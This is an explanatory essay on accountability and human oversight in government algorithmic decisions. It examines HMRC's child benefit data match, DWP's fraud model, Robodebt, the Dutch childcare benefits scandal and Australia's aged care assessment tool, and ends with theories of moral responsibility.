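# Human responsibility and critical literacy in algorithmic decisions about citizens

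## How an algorithmic decision about a citizen is made

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who obtains a visa, where police officers patrol and whether a defendant gets bail. An algorithmic decision tool is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces a score, flag, ranking or text that an official relies on to make one. This includes both machine learning, in which a computer derives patterns from past cases, and much simpler programs that apply rules written by people. Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), Australia's Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The department noted that most of the Australian government's systems are relatively simple sets of rules.

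Agencies adopt these tools because the law they administer is long and changes often, staff come and go, and a program applies the same formula to every claim. But it also repeats any mistake in that formula across many claims, as happened in Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. This risk raises three questions. What do the institutions and individuals who rely on a tool owe the people affected? What skills do they need to question its output? Who is accountable when a decision is wrong?

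### One claim, from the form to the letter

Rosa, an invented claimant, is a cleaner whose hours have fallen. She applies online for help with her rent, and the agency runs her form through a tool that estimates the risk of fraud. People settled nearly all of this process before she applied, though it looks automatic to her. A recent British case provides real examples of such choices. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays child benefit, matched its records against the Home Office's travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examines what followed.

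Somebody first decided what the tool was for. Rosa's agency wants to stop overpayments, but it could have looked for tenants who receive too little. HMRC expected its data match to save £366 million over five years, and measured performance by suspected frauds and losses prevented. When honest claimants ran into trouble, HMRC had little data on how they were faring.

The agency then collects the data. Rosa types in her income and address, and the agency adds her employer's earnings reports. HMRC chose information that airlines collect before a flight, which records an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancels can still appear as a departure. The Detail, in *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, described a family who came under suspicion after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

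An analyst turns the data into a rule or a model. HMRC and the Home Office settled on an absence of 12 weeks or longer. Rosa's agency trained a model on old claims, so somebody had to choose which of them counted as fraud. The model gives her a score of 0.71, and a manager has set the threshold for review at 0.65. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent. At 0.65, the agency reviews 500 claims, catching 100 frauds and wrongly reviewing 400 honest people. At 0.80, it reviews 150, catching 60 frauds and wrongly reviewing 90 honest people. Which threshold is better depends on how much a missed fraud matters compared with a wrongful review, and statistics cannot settle that. Rosa is honest, so her case is a false positive, meaning that the tool flagged it wrongly.

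Some settings change without anyone deciding to change them. The pilot of the child benefit match checked for absences in the previous 12 months. The first full rollout checked the previous five years, and HMRC noticed the difference only after the rollout had begun.

Rosa's file now reaches Daniel, a caseworker. A designer has decided whether his screen shows the number 0.71, a red banner, a list of reasons or nothing, and a manager has decided whether Rosa's payments continue while Daniel reviews the file. HMRC stopped payment as soon as it opened an enquiry.

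If Daniel has doubts, he sends a letter, and someone has also chosen its wording. HMRC sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while other travellers received a six-page letter. It did not use its own customer service specialists to design either letter. The agency also decides how long Rosa has to appeal, what evidence it accepts, and whether to tell her that a tool picked her out. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, though they could ask for a reconsideration or appeal. It let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents only after problems arose.

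### Fixed rules, statistical scores and generated text

The child benefit match is a fixed rule of the form "if this, then that". The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can check it. But the rule may misstate the law or measure the wrong thing. Twelve weeks without a recorded return is only a sign of emigration, and an unreliable one in Northern Ireland, where people flew out but came home through Ireland and across the land border, so they had no return flight on record.

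A statistical score estimates a probability from patterns in past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which support new claimants until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool, describes a classifier that learned from the outcomes of earlier requests and estimates the probability of fraud from the characteristics of a claim. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that staff review requests scoring above a threshold. People can't read such a model the way they read a rule, so they have to judge it by its results. DWP found fraud 2.9 times as often among requests the model marked as high risk as in a random sample. That ratio is respectable, but it doesn't show what share of the people under review had done anything wrong. In a letter to a parliamentary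 committee, DWP put the direct saving at under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused.

Generated text is the newest of the three. The Home Office uses a large language model, software that composes text from patterns in the writing it was trained on, to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues without them. Specialists had first checked every summary and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but it tested only summaries that had passed this check. The summaries had no references to the transcript, which made checking slower.

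An error in generated text is harder to identify than a wrong rule. A computer scientist told the committee behind the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that the same input can produce different text on different occasions. A legal opinion on the asylum tools, reported by the immigration law information service EIN, also notes that the software creates new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to the existing evidence. An official cannot tell from the summary alone that a detail has been left out.

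### Tools that decide, recommend or select

How a tool works is separate from what an agency lets it do. Agencies let some tools make the decision themselves, such as an airport gate that admits travellers or a program that calculates and awards a benefit. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no person played a meaningful part in it, and several laws treat such decisions more strictly.

Other tools recommend a decision to an official. The Attorney-General's Department lists arrangements in which a computer proposes a decision or fills in the decision letter and an official signs it off. In one of them, the official does no significant analysis. Whether a tool decides or only recommends therefore depends on how the official works as much as on the software, and nobody can tell which it does from the signature. An interview summary contains no recommendation, but it can determine which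 facts an official sees first.

A third use is to select whom to investigate. Selection can do harm before anyone decides the case, although agencies often present it as the mild use because a person still makes the decision. The child benefit match only selected claimants. HMRC knew that travel data could not establish where anyone lived, so it asked them for evidence, but it suspended their payments as soon as they were selected. In the first rollout, from August 2025, it opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office calculated that 38% ended with a finding of ineligibility. In 59%, roughly 14,000 cases, HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after checking payroll records. HMRC attributes the lower hit rate than in the pilot to its acceptance of confirmation by telephone, so a few of those 14,000 claimants may not have been eligible. Even with a generous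 allowance for that, thousands of families lost income before they had proved their case.

DWP's score had a lighter consequence. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the median delay was one day for people whom the model flagged and an official then approved. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, but a delay is a smaller harm than the sudden loss of a benefit. The harm falls unevenly. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and the referrals were correct about equally often, so in proportion to their numbers, more than twice as many non-UK nationals went through a review that did not end in refusal. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins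 to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* points out that people in such groups are more likely to have to find extra evidence.

DWP judges concerns about discrimination to be minimal and said it would retrain the model. After seeing classified material, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of European citizens in Britain, accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This does not remove the disparity, because a model can refer one group more often without data on who belongs to it, if other features of a claim are more common in that group.

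How much selection harms people depends heavily on what the agency does to them next. When HMRC restarted the match in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything.

### The parties, and three ways of answering

The legislature grants the powers. For the child benefit match, the Digital Economy Act let the two departments share data and required a pilot. The deployer is the institution that uses the tool in its own work, in this case HMRC. A senior official at the deployer should own the tool; DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the owner. The frontline official is the caseworker, assessor, police officer or judge who sees the output in an individual case. The provider develops and supplies the tool. It is often a company, or vendor, but DWP lists no third party behind its model, and another ministry did the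 matching for HMRC. The affected person is the person the decision is about, whether or not they are a citizen.

These roles can leave a gap in responsibility. During the pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked payroll records before any enquiry began and removed 12% of the matches, because those people evidently still worked in Britain. In May 2025 a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff moved this check to the end of the process. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. No senior official was responsible for the scheme, and staff felt they had the authority to make the change themselves. A cross-government board had recommended the wider rollout, but its remit was data sharing, and HMRC was responsible for how it treated claimants.

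Responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome. Accountability means having to explain oneself to a body that can impose consequences, and liability means having to pay or be punished under law. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes these terms slightly differently. It ties responsibility to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and treats accountability as an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain their reasons. It also warns that the terms' meanings vary between languages.

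In the child benefit case, blame, accountability and liability were separate. Members of the workshop may deserve some blame, and so may the managers who left the decision to them. HMRC as an institution had to account for itself to auditors and Parliament. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants only £3,200 in total, under its own redress policy and without any finding of liability.

### Human oversight and critical literacy

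Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor a tool and correct, refuse or stop its outputs. In an override, an official replaces the output in an individual case with their own decision. Governments rely heavily on oversight, but it can mean different things. In *Asylum*, Home Office minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the summary tool to decide it. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the campaigners Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the output against its source, and that applicants can neither see nor correct the summaries. Both accounts can be true, because an official may read a 50-page transcript with the summary already in mind and never compare the two. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output without enough checking.

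Oversight of this sort requires critical literacy, which is the ability to question an algorithmic output, to know what it measures, how often it is wrong and for whom, and when to reject it. A caseworker can operate the software competently, opening a file, completing the fields and issuing the right letter, without knowing whether to believe the flag on the file. In HMRC's payroll check, for example, staff had to judge whether a gap in someone's wages, an occupational pension or a company directorship counted for or against residence in Britain, and they needed to know that the payroll system does not cover the self-employed. HMRC could assign temporary workers to the enquiries faster than it could teach them to make these judgements.

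The frontline official is not always the person who most needs critical literacy. DWP hides the risk score from its caseworkers, does not tell them that the model made the referral, and mixes in control cases, so that they look at each request afresh. This sensibly guards against deference to the model, and DWP put "N/A" in the entry for required training. But caseworkers cannot question a score they do not know exists, so the people who chose the data, set the threshold and read the fairness figures must question it instead.

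## Official inquiries into failed tools and who answered for them

An official inquiry can demand emails and draft papers and question witnesses under oath, so it can often establish what people inside an agency knew while a tool was going wrong. Two of the fullest inquiries examined Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch tax authority's recovery of childcare benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, has since examined an aged care tool that is still in use.

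### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid welfare benefits, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. From 2015 to 2019, DHS ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits that people had supposedly received in error. The 2015–16 federal budget included an expected A$1.7 billion in savings from the scheme over five years.

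Employers tell the tax office how much each worker earned in a year. DHS's program spread that sum evenly over the period of the job, which was often recorded as the whole year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared. But entitlement to benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

Liam, an invented warehouse worker, earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no income. His A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight across all 26, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. In a simplified version of the real income test, the first A$100 of earnings each fortnight leaves the benefit unchanged and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The program therefore calculates that Liam was overpaid A$200 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, a debt of A$2,600, although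 he owes nothing. DHS added a 10% penalty to many such debts, which would bring his to A$2,860.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If Liam had received a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the whole year, with the same wages in the same fortnights, his benefit should have been reduced by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights he worked, a total of A$5,850. Averaging would have reduced it by A$200 in all 26 fortnights, a total of A$5,200. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and steady pay is least likely among people who move between casual work and benefits.

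DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. A mismatch was then only a reason for an officer to open the file, and the officer often obtained payslips from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. This slow process covered about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed officers from most cases, and by late 2016 DHS was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Robodebt letters asked people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure for their income on a website. Some people had moved house and never received a letter. Others confirmed the annual total because it was right, not knowing that the program would spread it evenly across the year unless they supplied payslips. The Department of Human Services had legal powers to get payslips from employers, but it left recipients to find them, sometimes from jobs that had ended years before. People on low incomes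 therefore had to disprove debts that the agency would normally have had to prove. The department passed unpaid debts to private collectors and took money out of tax refunds.

### The warnings about Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that averaging income did not fit the law, and the department's policy staff said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 stated that no new legislation was needed. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced how the warning came to be omitted. She found in her July 2023 report that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had seen a briefing that mentioned legislation and did not ask why it was no longer needed. Morrison rejected the finding.

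The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined the same episode in its March 2026 report and found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee. DSS, which had legal doubts about the scheme, was therefore working from false information supplied by DHS, which wanted it to go ahead.

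By early 2017 the trouble was public, with recipients sharing their letters online. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, warned senior managers in writing that staff were raising debts they had reason to think were wrong. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal but kept averaging. An appeal might have produced a public ruling. Decisions at Carney's level of the tribunal were private, so DHS could lose repeatedly without other recipients hearing of it.

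The Ombudsman at the time opened his own investigation, and his report of April 2017 criticised the letters and the website without declaring averaging unlawful. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled him during that investigation. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in draft advice that the debts had no legal basis, and DSS never had the draft finalised. The head of DHS also raised concerns about legality with the department's chief lawyer that year, but DHS continued averaging until November 2019.

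Ministers could have stopped Robodebt by refusing the proposal or suspending the scheme, and the head of either department could have stopped it by insisting on a final legal opinion. Taylor had no power to stop it, though she knew as much as anyone about how averaging affected individual files. Critical literacy at the front line was of little use here because nobody above her had to act on it.

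### Robodebt in court, and the penalties

A test case ended the averaging. Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a debt that DHS had partly recovered by taking her tax refund. In November 2019, before any trial, the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. The Solicitor-General, its chief legal adviser, had given it much the same advice two months earlier.

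A class action followed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in place of interest. Murphy called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. As for motive, he remarked that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy, which was sensible on the evidence he had, though that evidence did not include the papers Holmes later obtained.

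Lawyers for the recipients used those papers to reopen the case, alleging that officials had knowingly exceeded their powers, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Shared equally among 433,000 people, that is about A$1,100 each. This may be fair for someone who repaid a small false debt, but it looks inadequate for the worst cases. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

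Individuals faced much lighter consequences. A Royal Commission can't punish anyone, so Holmes referred people to bodies that could. The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces a code of conduct that covers federal officials but not ministers, announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code 97 times between them. Two were former heads of DHS, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Officials still in the service could be reprimanded, fined or demoted, but those who had left, including both department heads, faced no penalty beyond the finding itself.

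Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a sealed section of her report. The commission at first declined to investigate them, but reversed that decision after the official who oversees it criticised how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest. Its investigators began in April 2025 and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, including all six. They concluded that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. This clears the four of corruption as the statute defines it, but an official who never asks whether a scheme is lawful may still deserve a good deal of blame.

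The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of its most important evidence was their own statements to the investigation, which would not have been admissible in a criminal court. Witnesses give a fuller account of events when the law compels them to answer, but prosecutors usually can't use what they say.

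Holmes made 57 recommendations, two of which deal with automated decisions in general. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Recommendation 17.2 is that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems, both technically and for fairness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because the government had already acted on Holmes's advice about budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes make it harder to deceive a colleague or a watchdog, but they would not help anyone outside government check a formula, which is the purpose of 17.1.

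### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's central fault was a formula. In the Netherlands, a statistical model, a severe reading of the law and the conduct of officials all caused harm, though accounts of the affair often attribute all of it to the model.

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, pays parents childcare benefit in advance and settles the correct amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to predict which applications were likely to contain mistakes, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International studied the model in 2021 and reported that these officials had no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already found in July 2020 that the model used Dutch nationality as an indicator. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, because whether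 an applicant was Dutch had no bearing on entitlement once the tax authority knew that the applicant lived in the country legally. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud.

The model therefore helped determine who was reviewed, and did so unfairly. But the size of the debts came from the law on recovery, as the authority and the courts read it. For example, a mother might have received €10,000 in benefit and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill herself, but been able to prove only €800 of that. A proportionate rule would have had her repay a few hundred euros. The Belastingdienst would have reclaimed the entire €10,000, even if it had picked her file at random.

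The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could weigh the consequences and reclaim less. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions before the ruling, so judges and officials could have interpreted them more leniently all along. In a 2021 review of its own role, the court conceded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

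Officials also caused some of the harm, part of it without the model. After a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud became a political scandal in 2013, special teams began looking for dishonest childminding agencies. When a team suspected an agency, the Belastingdienst could stop payments to all its clients before establishing that any of them had done wrong. In the best-known case, this affected about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. When parents sent in documents, the authority told them their file was incomplete but not what was missing. It left relevant papers out of court files. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the normal repayment plan. A committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner described the treatment of these groups as institutionally biased.

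A better model would have spared some parents, especially foreign parents, the review. It would not have helped the clients of the Eindhoven agency, or a parent whom it correctly flagged over a missing receipt and who then lost a whole year's benefit.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside, and the memo did not become public until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the authority's treatment of the same families and also called for compensation. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the parents, had been fighting the cases for years. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents, which came late or with much of the text blacked out.

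A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") a month later. The report blamed ministers for wanting a hard line on fraud, parliament for passing a law with too little room for hardship, the tax authority for treating parents as a group rather than as individuals, and the administrative courts for failing to protect them. A second, much broader parliamentary inquiry into two decades of anti-fraud policy reached a similar verdict in February 2024 and warned that such a scandal could happen again. Spreading the blame this widely was accurate, but it made the affair harder to punish, since each institution could point to another that had allowed or required what it did.

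The sanctions were almost all political. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister during the worst years, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party in January 2021. The whole government resigned the next day, two months before an election, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. The finance ministry had reported the tax authority to prosecutors, who declined to open a case because they considered the authority immune as part of the state and saw no sign of an offence by individual officials. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality. The finance ministry paid it, so the cost fell on taxpayers, including the parents.

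Parents whom the recovery programme recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, have many of their public debts cancelled, and can claim more for greater losses. Their children receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age. Published figures for the number of victims measure different things. Early reports estimated that there were about 26,000 affected parents. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the programme had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Another figure, 270,000, is the number of people on a separate list of fraud suspicions kept by the tax authority, for which it received another fine. Many of them never claimed childcare benefit. The programme recognises parents who suffered biased treatment or excessive recovery, however the authority selected them, and none of these figures is a count of the model's false positives.

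### An aged care tool that assessors cannot overrule

In November 2025 Australia began using software to decide how much government-funded help an older person gets at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns a funding level in the Support at Home programme, and another assigns a priority for the waiting list. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it does not use machine learning.

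The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, and an error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The article says the designers based the rules on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need. The best method would have been to assess a large number of people, record which services they then received, and check whether those services had kept them well, but no published evidence suggests that anyone did this.

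The questionnaire combines 11 established clinical instruments, each with its own error rate. If every instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why combining 11 respectable instruments can produce a doubtful total. Many small errors would still leave the funding level unchanged.

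The natural safeguard would be an assessor who sees that the result makes no sense. Early guidance from the department promised assessors an override, as Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, but the department removed it before the launch. Officials conceded at a Senate hearing that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal. According to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026), Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had served on the working group behind the tool, considered the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

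The department defends the tool as a way to keep decisions consistent. Money for aged care is limited, and a standard rule is meant to give people with the same needs the same support, wherever they live and whoever interviews them. This argument is serious, because assessors with a free hand would differ in generosity, and some would give in to the families that pushed hardest. However, a fixed rule guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same result. Two assessors may still enter different answers for the same person, and if the rule undervalues a condition, it does so for everyone who has it. If assessors could override the tool and kept rejecting its results for one illness, the department would soon learn that the rule was at fault.

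The tool repeatedly failed, for example, to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable and kill within a few years. In June 2026, seven months after the launch and following complaints from patients and their families, the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, admitted in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities. He still called it a significant improvement on the previous system.

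When results were wrong, the department blamed the people who had entered the data. The Medical Republic, in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, objected that the department was forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes while holding them responsible for those mistakes. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had missed the point. The department may have been right about some cases, since a careless interview will make any calculation unreliable. But the only way to tell whether the input or the rule was at fault is to check the interview and then have independent clinicians judge the same person's needs. Without such a test, the department can blame the input without risk to itself, which leaves the assessor in what theorists call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controls.

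### How often the aged care tool is wrong

The available numbers support neither side very well. Rae said that about half of one per cent of assessments go to review, out of more than 130,000 in the March quarter. Liao gives the requests themselves: 989 since the launch, against 170 in the whole of the financial year 2024–25, under the previous system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed it in 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests turned out to have no legal standing. (That leaves 65 that her breakdown does not explain.)

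Where the department ruled on the substance, it changed the outcome 59% of the time. People who expect to win are the most likely to ask for a review, so this figure is weak evidence about the other assessments. Rae's figure of half of one per cent is equally weak evidence, because people have many reasons not to ask. They often don't know how the tool reached its result, and some are too ill for a dispute. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in the claim because they earn more when clients have more funding, and the examples don't show how often outcomes are wrong.

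The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. As HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted, it was limited from the start to the complaints and the administration of the system, and would not examine the algorithm itself. His report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

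Within those limits, the ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result even if they judged it clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, he also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. That finding weakens the common defence that the inputs were at fault, because the department was responsible for the quality of the assessors who supplied them.

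Anderson also found that the department had failed to comply with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions, three years after Holmes made them. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers turn into a funding level. The department published material on the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed the material but could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce a result from it.

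In its reply, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This also explains how the department could cite trials even though, as Liao reports, a Senate hearing had revealed that nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department had tested whether the questions worked, but not what happens to people when the answers go through the current rules and no assessor can step in.

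### The override bill and the government's alternatives

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, brought a bill to the Senate in 2026 to restore the override that the department had removed. According to Liao, the bill would let a qualified assessor change a result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. Aged Care Insite says assessors could step in where the tool had set someone's needs or priority too low. An override that only raises results protects the older person, but every correction costs the government money, which may help explain the resistance.

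The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026. The Australian Greens, in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), list themselves, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as its sponsors, and GC News' *Human touch back in care* adds that One Nation voted for it. The governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill then went to the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and in late October assessors still could not override the tool. A Senate committee has since also called for human override in an interim report with 19 recommendations, summarised in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee's members argued that the tool often underestimates what people need.

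Rae replied to the committee that the government had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion and that providers lacked capacity. He did not address the override, but the shortage he described limits what an override could achieve. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. When an assessor raises someone's priority, that person moves up the queue and everyone behind them waits a little longer.

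The government prefers a procedure it controls. On the day the bill passed, Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that Rae had promised to design a new form of oversight. An escalation pathway for complex cases followed. Assessors can use it to change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway sensible and asked for clearer routes of appeal. Anderson doubted that it was enough and recommended changing the law so that those who make the assessment decisions can substitute their own when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department merely noted the recommendation. A further review route, for exceptional circumstances, should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in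 the first half of that year.

These dates matter a great deal to someone who is declining fast. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* cites one complaint from Anderson's report, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. A family in that position could have waited most of that time before the new route opened.

Nobody had been punished for the tool's design by the time of the report. The Ombudsman can recommend and publish, but he can't discipline an official or order a department to pay. People who think their result is wrong can ask for a new decision, but this helps less if they have already spent months without care. However, Anderson reported within a year of the launch, when the government could still change the tool, whereas Holmes reported almost four years after DHS had stopped averaging.

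### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Examining the software could not have revealed that Withnell misled his colleagues about Robodebt, or that Palmen had written a memo in the Dutch case. Knowing what officials did affects how a failure should be judged morally. An agency that makes an honest mistake in a formula owes people a correction and a refund, but one that continues after its own lawyers object also owes them an explanation. Such knowledge can also affect compensation, as the further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims shows.

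Inquiries are also good at reconstructing a chain of command. In both completed cases, the warnings came from people with little power, such as a compliance officer and an in-house lawyer, and stopped somewhere above them. Investigators can find that point only if the warnings were written down and kept. A department whose staff raise doubts by telephone will leave less evidence of those doubts than one whose staff send emails, even if it behaved worse.

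Hindsight is also a problem for inquiries. Investigators who know that a tool failed will notice the one memo that predicted the failure, and can easily forget that officials saw it among hundreds of others. This is little excuse in Robodebt, where the same legal objection came up repeatedly over five years, but it might be a better one for an agency that heard a single doubtful opinion.

We cannot tell from inquiries into scandals how common such failures are, because governments order these inquiries after a public outcry. Tools that work well never receive one, and neither do tools whose victims are too few or too isolated to be heard. Even within a single case, the totals can mislead. The Robodebt settlement covers 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully raised a debt, but some of them had been overpaid by some amount. To learn how often a tool is wrong, somebody has to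 check a sample of all its results, including those that nobody disputed. No such check has appeared for the aged care tool.

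## Theories of who is responsible when a tool shapes the decision

The inquiries established what officials knew about failing tools and what they did about them. Whether those officials deserve blame is a separate question. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and had enough control to act differently. A tool can make both conditions harder to meet for everyone involved, and theorists disagree about what this means for responsibility.

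### Knowledge and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming him, we might ask whether he knew what the button did, realized that pressing it was wrong, could foresee an injury, and believed he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instructions unread. Philosophers call such an earlier failure a benighting act.

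Daniel, the caseworker reviewing Rosa's claim, sees a red banner on her file. He knows a refusal would hurt her. He may not know that the model behind the banner is wrong about four in five of the claims it flags. He also has little control if he must clear 30 files a day and needs a supervisor's signature to override the banner.

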